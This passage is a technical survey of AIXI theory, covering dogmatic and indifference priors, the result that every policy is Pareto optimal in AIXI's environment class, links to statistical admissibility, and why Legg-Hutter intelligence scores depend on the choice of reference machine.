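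A single random deviation from the chosen policy would therefore have been enough to free the agent from the dogmatic prior. But a Bayes-optimal agent acts at random only when it is indifferent between actions, and here it strictly prefers to follow the policy, so it never deviates.

The fear could still be correct, because the twins belong to the environment class and any of them could be the true environment. If one of them is, the dogmatic agent keeps collecting its 0.3 while an agent that tests arm B loses everything. The agent can find out which case it is in only by testing arm B.

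### How long the dogma lasts

The theorem guarantees that the agent follows π at each step where V(π, ξ | h) is above ε, so its practical importance depends on how long the value stays above ε.

A designer can make the agent follow π for any finite number of steps k by choosing ε small enough. With finitely many actions, observations and rewards, there are only finitely many histories of up to k steps. After each of them, V(π, ξ | h) is positive, because the class contains an environment that reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever. Since there are finitely many of these values, one of them is the smallest. If ε is below it, the agent follows π for k steps in every environment, including those where π receives no reward.

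Whether the agent follows π forever depends on the true environment μ. By on-policy convergence, the forecast V(π, ξ | h) approaches the true value V(π, μ | h) as long as the agent follows π. If the true value stays above some level c greater than ε, the forecast will therefore stay above ε from some step onwards. But the forecast might fall below ε before then, and if the agent leaves π at that point, the prior never again forces it to follow π.

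If μ is deterministic, a small enough ε makes the agent follow π forever. While the agent follows π, the posterior weight of μ never falls below its prior weight w(μ), so the forecast is always at least w(μ) · c. For example, if w(μ) is 0.001 and the true value of π is always at least 0.3, any ε below 0.0003 is small enough.

For a noisy μ, the posterior weight can fall temporarily by chance. But when μ generates the history, 1/w(μ | h) is a martingale, so its expected next value never exceeds its present one. (Leike uses this in his proof of the self-optimising theorem.) The probability that it ever grows to a hundred times its starting value is therefore at most 1%. If ε is below 0.000003 in the same example, the agent follows π forever with probability at least 99%.

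However, the designer has to fix ε without knowing μ, and the weights w(μ) come arbitrarily close to zero across the class. So no single ε guarantees that the agent will always follow π in every environment where π does reasonably well. The prior determines what the agent does early on, but whether it keeps following π depends on the actual rewards.

### Imitating any policy

Leike and Hutter prove that, under discounting, an AIXI can imitate any computable policy π as closely as one likes. For every ε > 0, there is a mixture ξ′ whose Bayes-optimal policies all have a value within ε of π's value in every environment, even an incomputable one. Their proof uses a dogmatic prior that enforces π over the agent's effective horizon, after which the remaining discount weight is too small to change the value by more than ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this horizon is 44 steps.

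If the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps, then for every deterministic policy π there is a mixture ξ′ in which π's action is the only optimal one at every step up to m. In this case π doesn't have to be computable, since a program can store its actions for the finitely many relevant histories in a table. Leike and Hutter summarise this result as "every policy is an AIXI".

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even on simpler tasks. In a bandit problem, it can keep the agent on any arm with a positive expected reward. In a Markov decision process, it can keep the agent in any loop that yields positive reward.

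The effect of a dogmatic prior is most striking in sequence prediction, where Bayesian methods have their best guarantees. Suppose the agent has to predict the bits of a computable sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. Let π be a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and the rest incorrectly, so its average reward is 1/3. With the matching dogmatic prior and a long enough horizon, AIXI follows π and earns the same average reward, while guessing by coin toss would get half the bits right on average.

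A Bayesian predictor with the same universal prior would make only finitely many errors on this sequence. The agent has the same information, since it can infer from a reward of 0 for predicting a 1 that the bit was 0. But the agent treats its prediction as an action that could have consequences. Its class contains environments in which a correct prediction at the wrong moment leads to hell, and the dogmatic prior gives those environments most of the weight.

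### Where the threat fails

Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction with a one-step horizon. They write that such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it." The reason is a little less direct than this suggests, because the twins withhold the reward for the step on which the agent departs from the policy, as well as all later rewards. In the two-arm problem, an agent with a one-step horizon still compares 0.3 for arm A with 0.09 for arm B, and still conforms.

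Prediction is different because a wrong answer earns no reward. A one-step agent therefore learns to expect 0 from following π when π is about to predict wrongly. The correct answer always keeps some positive expected reward, because the true environment retains its share of the weight. So the agent eventually gives a correct answer that π would not have given, and the reward it receives rules out the twins.

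A longer horizon helps keep the agent following π because the agent looks ahead to the next bit that π gets right. The table gives the true value of following π at each point in its three-bit cycle.

| Discount γ | Next prediction is correct | Correct one is a step later | Correct one is two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
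| near 0 | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 |

With ε = 0.1, the theorem covers the first two rows once the agent's forecasts are accurate. In the third row, the value falls to 0.03 at one point in each cycle, and the agent may then do better by departing from the policy.

The same reasoning applies to any policy that earns almost nothing. Suppose π yields no reward in a deterministic environment μ, while some other policy could still obtain a value of v after any history. Departing from π is then always worth at least ε · w(μ) · v. If the agent followed π forever, its forecast of its own value would have to approach zero and would eventually fall below that amount, so the agent must depart from π at some point. For example, Leike and Hutter's lazy agent keeps doing nothing only where doing nothing yields reward. Elsewhere it may take a very long time to act, since ε · w(μ) · v can be tiny.

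Restricting the agent's environment class can also protect the agent from dogmatic priors. The proof needs hell, or something close to it, and a class of ergodic Markov decision processes contains no hell. Hutter showed that with such a class and a horizon that keeps growing, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best attainable value under every prior with positive weights. The agent's own class must be restricted, because even when the true environment is ergodic, AIXI still gives weight to environments with traps, and a dogmatic prior can use those traps.

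Leike notes that even the restricted class is not safe when the agent's horizon is bounded. A long enough punishment then has the same effect as an endless one. For example, pulling arm B might lead to a locked room where the agent receives no reward and has a one in a thousand chance of getting out at each step. This environment is ergodic, but for an agent with γ = 0.9, entering the room is worth only about 0.003. If the agent assigns a probability of 90% to the locked room and 10% to arm B paying 0.9, then trying B is worth about 0.092, while staying with arm A is worth 0.3, so the agent never tries B. With the weights 1/t², the same agent becomes far-sighted enough that losing a thousand steps no longer matters much. From about step 2,800 onwards, trying B is worth more than staying with A forever, so the agent eventually pulls B.

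### Self-confirming equilibrium

A similar situation occurs in game theory, in the self-confirming equilibrium that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Each player responds optimally to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs agree with everything the player observes, but they may be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise. For example, a firm might stay out of a market because it believes the established seller would start a ruinous price war, when in fact the seller would give way. Because the firm never enters, it never sees anything that contradicts its belief.

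The dogmatic agent and its environment form a one-player version of this. The agent's forecasts are accurate along the path it takes, and it is wrong only about the paths it avoids. Rothschild's seller, who abandoned the better price after two net failures, was in a similar but milder position, because the seller had collected some evidence first.

Considering every possibility about the seller would not necessarily prevent the firm's mistake. The dogmatic prior gives positive weight to every environment in the class, including the one in which departing is harmless and profitable, yet the false belief persists. The size of the feared loss also matters. A patient firm may enter the market to find out what happens if it risks only one bad year, just as the patient agent tried an arm when a bad one would waste only one pull. The firm won't enter if it expects permanent ruin.

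### Two other bad priors

A dogmatic prior makes one policy the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter also constructed an indifference prior, which makes all policies equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The agent's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The construction scrambles the agent's actions. For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, it starts with a reference machine U and defines a new machine U′ that treats the first m bits of every program as a key. U′ runs the rest of the program on U, but first combines each of the agent's actions with the corresponding key bit using exclusive or (xor), which leaves the action unchanged if the bit is 0 and swaps it for the other action if the bit is 1.

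A universal prior based on U′ gives all 2ᵐ keys the same weight. Together, the keys turn any sequence of m actions the agent chooses into every possible sequence exactly once. The mixture is therefore the same average over all action sequences whichever one the agent chooses, so the agent's choice doesn't affect its expected reward.

In the two-arm problem with payments of 0.3 and 0.9, each bit of the key works like a fresh coin toss that decides which lever is connected to which arm for one pull. Every pull therefore has an expected reward of 0.6 under this prior, whatever the agent has experienced. After the first pull, the agent can tell from the payment which arm it really pulled, and so it learns the first bit of the key. But the second pull depends on the second bit, and the first bit gives no information about it.

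With more than two actions, the machine can number them and shift each one cyclically by an amount that the key specifies. Leike and Hutter regard U′ as unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and must be built for one particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m steps, the machine doesn't scramble its later actions, and the agent is no longer indifferent.

Leike's third example, the Gödel prior, concerns AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of limited length and running time. Each program outputs actions and an estimate of the reward they will bring. AIXItl admits a program only if it finds a proof, of limited length, that the program never overestimates this reward. It then follows the admitted program with the highest estimate.

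Leike constructed a reference machine that also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and outputs an impossible value of 2 if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine computes exactly what the original one did. But a proof from these axioms that a program's claims are sound would also prove that the search never succeeds, and so that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency. AIXItl therefore admits no programs, whatever its limits on length, time and proofs, and never acts. Unlike the other two bad priors, this one leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged and only prevents the proofs that AIXItl relies on.

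### Experiments in small mazes

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran approximate versions of these Bayesian agents in simulated mazes. The agents started from a uniform prior, so the experiments show how such agents explore when the prior isn't designed to discourage exploration, but they don't test a dogmatic prior.

The standard maze was a 10 by 10 grid of tiles with one hidden dispenser. The agent lost 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 points for each collision with a wall. At each step on the dispenser's tile, it had a 75% chance of receiving 100 points. The discount factor was γ = 0.99, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Exact planning was infeasible, so the agents looked only six steps ahead and estimated values from 600 simulated futures per decision.

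The researchers compared two environment classes. In one, the agent knew the maze and was unsure only where the dispenser was. In the other, it also had to learn the layout and how often a dispenser gave a reward. The agent explored more of the maze with the second class, but in both cases it had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150. In a larger 20-by-20 maze, it explored much of the grid but missed the more rewarding dispenser near the top and settled for a worse one lower down.

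This looks like Orseau's "good enough" effect, but the cause is less clear than in the proofs. With γ = 0.99, an agent that planned properly would look hundreds of steps ahead, so the six-step limit may cause part of the failure.

One comparison by Aslanides and colleagues bears on the choice of prior. They compared the uniform-prior agent with one that acts on the simplest hypothesis not yet refuted, where "simple" meant roughly that the dispenser was close to the starting corner. In a maze whose dispenser always gave reward, the second agent did significantly better, because the uniform-prior agent tended to head deeper into the maze before it had checked the tiles nearby. Aslanides (2016) adds in *AIXIjs*, the thesis behind the paper, that one of the simplest hypotheses happened to be true in this maze. The bias towards nearby tiles helped because the dispenser was close to the start,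 and a bias towards the far corner would presumably have done harm.

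## 2015: the proof that every policy is Pareto optimal

A designer worried about dogmatic priors might look for a standard that does not involve the prior, and Pareto optimality seems to be one. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Hutter's proof that Bayes-optimal policies are Pareto optimal holds for all positive prior weights, so it also covers an AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

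In the same 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class of environments that contains AIXI's whole environment class. This includes a policy that always takes the same action, a policy that minimises its expected reward, and policies that no program can compute. Leike later showed that the class only has to contain the computable environments, not the broader set of lower semicomputable ones, and extended the theorem to policies that randomise.

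### The buddy environment

Suppose that a deterministic policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then some policy π′ dominates it, so π′ has a higher value than π in some environment. There must therefore be a history that both policies can produce, after which they choose different actions while some discount weight is still left. (If they differed only after the end of a finite lifetime, they would have the same value in every environment.) Let h be the shortest such history, and let k be the step at which the policies then differ, so that h covers the first k − 1 steps.

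Leike and Hutter then build what they call a buddy environment, ν, which favours π. For the first k − 1 steps, ν returns the observations and rewards recorded in h, whatever the agent does. At step k, the action that π would take leads to heaven and any other action leads to hell.

Both policies act as in h until step k, so both collect the same rewards during the replay. Then π gets a reward of 1 forever and π′ gets 0 forever. The difference in value is

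V(π, ν) − V(π′, ν) = Γₖ/Γ₁,

the share of the discount weight that is left at step k. This is positive, so π′ does worse than π in ν. Since ν belongs to the class, π′ does not dominate π after all.

The buddy is computable even if π is not, because its program contains a list of k − 1 observations and rewards and the name of one action, and never has to run π, unlike the hostile twins of the dogmatic prior. Each buddy only has to work against rival policies that diverge from π at one particular history, and rivals that diverge elsewhere need other buddies. An incomputable policy therefore has infinitely many buddies, but no single program has to contain them all.

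The argument also works with π and π′ swapped, so π′ has a buddy environment in which π does worse. Therefore, no policy dominates any other in a class that contains all computable environments. Any two policies either have the same value in every environment, or each does better than the other in at least one.

### Two policies that part at step 5

Suppose the discount is γ = 0.9 and there are two arms, A and B. Policy π pulls A forever, while π′ pulls A four times and then B forever. If A always gives a reward of 0.3 and B always gives 0.9, π′ looks like an obvious improvement, with a value of 0.69 against 0.30 for π.

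The shared history is four pulls of A that give a reward of 0.3 each. The buddy of π gives 0.3 for four steps, then 1 forever if the agent pulls A at step 5 and 0 forever if it pulls B. The first four steps carry about 34% of the discount weight and contribute 0.10 to the value of each policy. On the remaining 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, π gets a reward of 1 and π′ gets 0. So π has a value of 0.76 in this environment and π′ has 0.10, which is 0.66 less than the policy it was supposed to dominate.

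The table adds a third policy and two more buddies. In the two middle buddies, the agent receives 0.3 at each of the first four steps, whichever arm it pulls.

| Policy | A pays 0.3, B pays 0.9 | Heaven for A at step 5, hell for B | Heaven for B at step 5, hell for A | Heaven for A at step 1, hell for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Pull A four times, then B | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 1 |
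| Always pull B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0 |

For any two rows, each has a column in which it is ahead of the other, so none of these policies dominates another.

The later the two policies diverge, the less the rival loses. If they diverge at step 50, the loss is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006. Even that loss prevents the rival from dominating the other policy, because Pareto dominance rules out a loss of any size in any environment, however implausible.

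In the earlier two-arm class, where A gives a reward of 0.3 and B gives either 0.9 or 0, trying B once and then keeping the better arm dominates always pulling B. Suppose we add a buddy environment in which the first reward is 0 and a second pull of B leads to heaven. Always pulling B has value 0.9 there, and trying B once has value 0. But always pulling B is still dominated by a policy that tries B twice before keeping the better arm. That policy also gets 0.9 in the new environment, and it gets 0.243 where B always gives 0, while always pulling B gets 0. To make always pulling B Pareto optimal, the class needs another buddy with two rewards of 0 before heaven, then one with three, and so on. The class of all computable environments contains all of them.

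### Policies that randomise

If π and π′ randomise, let h be the first history after which they give some action different probabilities. Each policy's action probabilities add up to 1, so at least one action α is more likely under π than under π′. In the buddy for this case, α leads to heaven at step k and every other action leads to hell.

Let q be the probability that the agent takes the actions in h during the replay. It is the same for both policies, because they agree until then. The lead of π in the buddy is

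q · [π(α | h) − π′(α | h)] · Γₖ/Γ₁,

where π(α | h) is the probability that π takes α after h. If both policies toss a coin at each of the first four steps, and at step 5 they take α with probability 0.9 and 0.4, the lead is 1/16 · 0.5 · 0.66, or about 0.02.

This formula holds only if reaching heaven also requires the agent's earlier actions to match h. Leike defines the buddy so that only the action at step k counts, but he calculates the values for the stricter version. The looser version can give two different policies the same value. Suppose both policies choose between A and B by coin toss at step 1. At step 2, π repeats its first action and π′ switches to the other one. Each policy then chooses A at step 2 half the time, so both have the same value in an environment where only choosing A at step 2 matters. If the agent must choose A at both steps to reach heaven, π gets there half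 the time and π′ never does. The stricter buddy is just as easy to program.

### Why the older theorem is still true

Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal still holds in AIXI's class, as it does in every other. He called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent. But every policy meets that condition in AIXI's class, so the proof gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy there.

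For an agent with a finite lifetime, Hutter's theorem implies the triviality result. The indifference prior makes every policy Bayes-optimal, so by the theorem every policy is Pareto optimal. That prior works only for a finite lifetime, so the proof for an infinite lifetime needs the buddies.

### How small the class can be

The proof also works for a much smaller class than that of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter note that a buddy is a finite-state partially observable Markov decision process, which has a finite number of internal states and gives the agent observations that need not reveal the current state. The buddy in the worked case needs only seven states, five to track the step plus heaven and hell. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal even in the class of all finite-state partially observable Markov decision processes.

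The proof doesn't need heaven and hell either, though they are convenient. Suppose the buddy of π gives a reward of 1 for pulling A at step 5 and no reward at any later step, whatever the agent does. An agent that takes the wrong action at step 5 loses only that one reward, so π's value is higher by the weight of that step, 0.1 · 0.9⁴, or about 0.066.

Even an ergodic process works. Suppose the process repeats a cycle of seven steps: four give a reward of 0.3 each, the fifth gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and the last two give 0. The policy π gets the reward at step 5 and π′ doesn't. At worst, π′ gets the reward at steps 12, 19, 26 and so on, and π never does. But those later steps have a total weight of only 0.060, so the value of π is still higher by at least 0.005. For other discounts, a longer cycle has the same effect.

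A growing horizon protects agents in ergodic Markov decision processes from dogmatic priors, but only in how well they do from some late step onwards. Pareto optimality compares values from the first step, so even a single reward at step 5 always counts toward them.

The proof needs an environment in which the right action depends on the exact history. In the seven-step cycle, the agent can see the same payment of 0.3 four times in a row and then face a different situation. In an ordinary Markov decision process, what follows an observation cannot depend on how many times the agent has already seen it.

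### Classes in which Pareto optimality excludes something

Bandits are the extreme case, because each arm's chance of giving a reward stays the same whatever the agent does. In the class of three-armed bandits where arms 1 and 2 each give reward 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and arm 3 always gives 0, a policy is not Pareto optimal if it might pull arm 3 at a step with positive discount weight. A rival policy can pull arm 1 whenever the original would pull arm 3, ignore the reward, and continue as if arm 3 had given 0. Its other pulls have the same chances of reward as before, so it never does worse, and it can do better in every bandit where arm 1 sometimes gives a reward. If the original policy is certain to pull arm 3 at step 5, and arm 1 gives a reward half the time, the rival gains about 0.033.

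This argument fails for the class of all computable environments, because in some of them pulling arm 3 leads to heaven, and in others pulling arm 1 at step 5 ruins all later rewards.

Pareto optimality also excludes some policies when no arm is known to be worthless. Suppose two arms pay 1 with unknown probabilities p₁ and p₂. One policy pulls each arm once and then commits forever to the arm that did worse. A sensible rival commits to the arm that did better, and both stay with arm 1 if the two payments were equal. At every step from the third onwards, the rival's expected reward is higher by

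p₁(1 − p₂)(p₁ − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)(p₂ − p₁) = (p₁ − p₂)².

The first term covers the case in which only arm 1 paid, and the second the case in which only arm 2 paid. A square is never negative, so the rival does at least as well in every such bandit and better whenever the arms differ. With probabilities of 80% and 20%, the rival's advantage is 0.36 per step.

But Pareto optimality is a weak standard even among bandits. A policy that always pulls arm 1 learns nothing about arm 2, so it averages 0.01 reward per step in a bandit where arm 1 gives a reward of 1 1% of the time and arm 2 does so 99% of the time. The policy is still Pareto optimal as long as the class of environments includes a bandit in which arm 1 gives a reward half the time and arm 2 never does. Always pulling arm 1 is the best policy in that bandit. Another policy can match it there only by pulling arm 1 after every sequence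 of rewards and non-rewards from arm 1, because each such sequence has a positive probability. But then the other policy never pulls arm 2 in any other bandit either, so it gets the same reward everywhere and doesn't dominate the first policy.

The same dependence on the class appears in prediction. Suppose a forecaster states the probability that a coin lands heads and is scored by the squared distance from the true probability. If every coin in the class has a probability of heads between 20% and 80%, a forecast of 90% is not Pareto optimal, because 80% is closer to the truth for all of them. If the class also includes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the forecast of 90% becomes Pareto optimal. Hutter proved that under this score no other forecaster does at least as well as the Bayes mixture in every environment. He also noted that under some other measures, such as the absolute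 distance, another forecaster can dominate the mixture. So Pareto optimality rules out some forecasters when the class is restricted enough.

### Admissibility in statistics

Statisticians call the same property admissibility. A decision rule turns data into a decision and has an expected loss in each possible state of the world. The rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it by having an expected loss that is no higher in any state and lower in at least one.

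For example, a statistician sees one toss of a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and has to guess which. Guessing the 80% coin after heads and the 20% coin after tails is wrong 20% of the time, whichever coin it is. Doing the reverse is wrong 80% of the time, so the first rule dominates it. Always guessing the 80% coin is admissible, because it is never wrong when the coin is the 80% one.

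In the 1940s Abraham Wald began to prove complete class theorems. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it, so a decision maker can ignore the rules outside. *On Experiments* (2025) states the simplest form of Wald's result, that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior. In the coin example, following the toss is Bayes-optimal if the prior probability of the 80% coin is between 20% and 80%, and always naming that coin is Bayes-optimal if that probability is higher.

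*Towards Machine Wald* (2015) lists three conditions for one version of the general theorem: the possible distributions of the data have densities, the loss is a convex function of the decision, and the set of decisions is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). Lucien Le Cam later removed the first and last. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) explains that without compactness the Bayes-optimal rules generally do not form a complete class, so their limits must be included too. A Bayes-optimal rule can also be inadmissible if its prior gives some possibility no weight. For example, an agent that is certain arm B pays 0.9 expects to lose nothing by always pulling B, even though that policy is dominated.

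In statistics these theorems often narrow the choice considerably. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) studies forecasts of the whole probability distribution of a future observation. It proves that no admissible method randomises and that every admissible method is Bayes-optimal in a generalised sense that allows priors whose total weight is infinite. Under the usual logarithmic loss, randomising is inadmissible because announcing the average of two different forecasts has a lower expected loss than choosing between them by coin toss.

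Wald's pattern also holds for deterministic policies in AIXI's class, but it doesn't rule any of them out. Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI imitate it to within ε in every environment. An incomputable deterministic policy can be approximated just as closely by a computable one that stores the original's actions for the first k steps in a table. So every deterministic policy is a limit of Bayes-optimal policies, and every one is undominated.

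Some Pareto optimal policies are only limits of Bayes-optimal policies. Suppose arm A never gives a reward and arm B always gives 0.9. Always pulling A is Pareto optimal, but no universal prior makes it Bayes-optimal, for the same reason that a dogmatic prior cannot make an agent keep following a policy that gets no reward.

Admissibility rules out more in the coin problem because the loss is known. Naming the wrong coin is a mistake in every state the statistician considers. In general reinforcement learning, the environment also determines the rewards, so for any history and any action, the class contains an environment in which that action is the right one. The same is true of the coin problem if the statistician doesn't know whether wrong answers or right answers lose a point. A rule then loses in one case whatever it gains in the other, so no rule dominates any other, and contradicting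 the toss becomes admissible.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Hutter derives a similar result for prediction. Suppose a predictor must forecast 100 bits, each of which matches the corresponding entry in a hidden list of zeros and ones with probability 75%. A predictor that knows the list makes 25 errors on average. Averaged over all 2¹⁰⁰ lists with equal weight, any predictor that doesn't know the list makes exactly 50, because the earlier bits give no information about the next entry.

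A theorem of this kind implies that no predictor dominates another, since a dominating predictor would have a better average. But the theorem also depends on the weights. A universal prior gives more weight to simple lists, such as a list of all 1s, so a predictor that looks for simple patterns has a better average than one that ignores them. Equal positive weights on infinitely many environments also cannot add up to 1, so this kind of average does not exist for AIXI's class.

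Leike and Hutter's theorem doesn't involve weights, so it holds for every choice of prior. But it is a weaker result, because policies that don't dominate one another can still have very different averages. In the table of three policies and four environments, with equal weights on the four columns, always pulling A averages 0.54, switching to B at step 5 averages 0.64, and always pulling B averages 0.44. With 90% of the weight on the second column and the rest spread evenly over the others, always pulling A has the highest average.

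## After 2015: intelligence scores that depend on the prior, and the search for a natural one

Pareto optimality cannot rank policies in AIXI's class, but a prior-weighted average can. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed such an average as a general measure of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π as

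Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over the class and each value counts from the first step. Their version used the weights 2^(−K(ν)) and, instead of discounting, a limit on the total reward that an environment can give.

They claimed that the measure does not depend on "any subjective criteria", but conceded that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected this effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter's bad priors show that it can be large.

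### One standard under three names

A policy's intelligence score is the same weighted average as its value in the mixture before any history, so

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ).

A policy therefore has the highest possible score exactly when it is Bayes-optimal. Balanced Pareto optimality compares policies by the same sum. As Leike points out, Bayes optimality, balanced Pareto optimality and maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence are the same property.

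Balanced Pareto optimality and maximal intelligence both restate AIXI's definition, although they had looked like two separate results in its favour. AIXI gets the top score because the scale uses AIXI's own prior. A more informative test is to score an AIXI built with one prior on a scale built with another.

### How far a score can move

No policy scores 0 or 1, because the class contains heaven and hell. If each has a weight of 1%, every score lies between 0.01 and 0.99. The policy that minimises expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister, has the lowest score. No program can compute AIXI, but a program that stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table can get close to its score. With γ = 0.9, a table of 44 steps is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score, which is the highest, and a 44-step table of the twin sister's actions comes equally close to the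 lowest.

The simplest example of a distorted scale uses an environment in which the first action leads permanently to heaven if it is α and to hell if it is β. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 0.999 and spread the remaining 0.001 over the whole class according to some universal prior, so the result is still a universal prior. Any policy that starts with α scores above 0.999, and any policy that starts with β scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments. Only a policy that randomises its first action can score in between.

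Leike and Hutter use such constructions to prove three results about intelligence scores.

First, some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on any given scale. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow the table of the twin sister's first 44 actions. With γ = 0.9, this AIXI's value is within 0.01 of the twin sister's in every environment, so its average is within 0.01 of the lowest score. A longer table brings the average closer to that score.

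Second, any given AIXI scores close to zero on at least one scale. If its first action is α, the scale can give a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which α leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. This AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The proof uses only AIXI's first action, so it applies to every policy that doesn't randomise its first action.

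Third, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the top of some scale. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate the policy to within ε in every environment, so their scores on the scale that uses this prior also differ by less than ε. AIXI has the highest score on that scale, so the policy's score is within ε of the highest.

The highest score on such a scale may still be low. Under the dogmatic prior that made the agent refuse a sure 0.9 from arm B, always pulling A gets the top score, 0.3, and always pulling B scores 0.09. On the original scale, always pulling B scores 0.9. The heaven-or-hell environment gives a stronger version of the third result with a shorter proof. If the policy's first action leads to heaven, its score is at least 0.999. This also holds for incomputable policies, but every other policy with the same first action gets the same high score.

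### Why AIXI has no invariance theorem

Intelligence scores are invariant to the choice of reference machine only in a limited sense. Changing the machine changes the weight of each environment by at most a constant factor, so it changes the score of a fixed policy by at most the same factor. *Universal Intelligence* mentions this constant and describes it as some protection against the choice of machine.

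Such a factor adds only a few errors in prediction, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the weight, but it applies directly to an intelligence score. If the factor is 1,000, a policy that scores 0.8 on one scale is certain to score at least 0.0008 on another. This guarantees very little, because all scores lie between 0 and 1.

An invariance theorem for AIXI would have to limit how much reward an agent loses when its designer picks a different machine. But the first result shows that the loss can cover almost the entire range of scores. Giving the agent more time does not help either, because in some environments a dogmatic agent follows its policy forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Hutter was therefore wrong to expect that the choice of machine would not matter, at least if every universal machine is allowed.

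They call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence and credit this view to Peter Sunehag and Hutter's 2014 paper, *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World*, in which the two also anticipated that a bad machine could do serious harm.

### Can a rule exclude the contrived machines?

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines they designed to make AIXI fail are unnatural, but it is hard to find a general rule that excludes such machines. This difficulty complicates the objection that nobody would choose one by accident and that a designer could simply use a natural machine instead.

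One candidate is the length of the compiler that lets one machine run another's programs. Hutter had suggested in his 2005 book that the chosen machine should have a short compiler on some standard machine U. One could also require a short compiler in the other direction. The table gives upper bounds for the three bad priors, where K(x) is the length of the shortest description of x on U.

| Prior | Extra bits to run U on the altered machine | Extra bits to run the altered machine on U |
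|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m steps | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |
| Gödel prior | 0 | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant |

For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.001, the altered machine needs only ten extra bits to run a program written for the original machine. Those bits multiply the program's weight by 1/1,024, which is roughly ε. A compiler that lets the original machine run the altered machine's programs has to describe the original machine, the chosen policy and ε. If the policy is a table of a million arbitrary actions, this description takes about a million bits, and a limit on compiler length would exclude the altered machine. The description is very short if the policy is "do nothing".

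A limit on compiler length therefore excludes complicated dogmas but allows simple ones. It also excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because a machine built for a million steps needs a million extra bits to run an ordinary program. The Gödel prior easily meets the limit, because its machine computes exactly the same outputs as the original.

Leike and Hutter themselves point out another weakness of the rule. A compiler's length depends on the standard machine U, so someone still has to choose U. *Universal Intelligence* had suggested limiting the number of states and symbols the machine uses. But a machine that favours a simple dogma is little more than an ordinary machine with a short extra rule, so only a tight limit would exclude it.

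### Müller's random walk through the machines

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to weight the machines without choosing one as the standard. He began with an ordinary machine and a contrived one. Given the input 0, the contrived machine prints a particular string of a million random bits. If the input starts with 1, it runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. The string has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine and more than 1/2 on the contrived one.

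The contrived machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Müller hoped to identify unnatural machines in general by how hard they are for other machines to imitate.

To do this, he imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. After reading one bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some machine would treat a whole program, so each bit is a step from one machine to another. At least one of the two possible steps leads to another universal machine. If both do, a coin toss decides between them. If the share of steps this random walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value in the long run, that share could serve as the machine's weight. The walk would rarely reach contrived machines, so they would get little weight.

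But the walk does not settle down. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which Mᵢ reads i bits and then behaves like the next machine in the chain, unless all i bits are 0. Only in that case does the walk leave the chain and return to an ordinary machine. The probability that a walk starting at M₁ never leaves is

1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · … ≈ 0.29.

The walk therefore has at least a 29% chance of going down the chain and never coming back. The long-run proportion of every machine is zero, so the method yields no weights.

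One could leave out the machines that cause the problem, and Müller found infinite sets of machines for which the walk does converge. In one of them, a particular string in the input makes every machine reset to the same universal machine, so the walk keeps returning to it. But the weights depend on which string and universal machine one picks.

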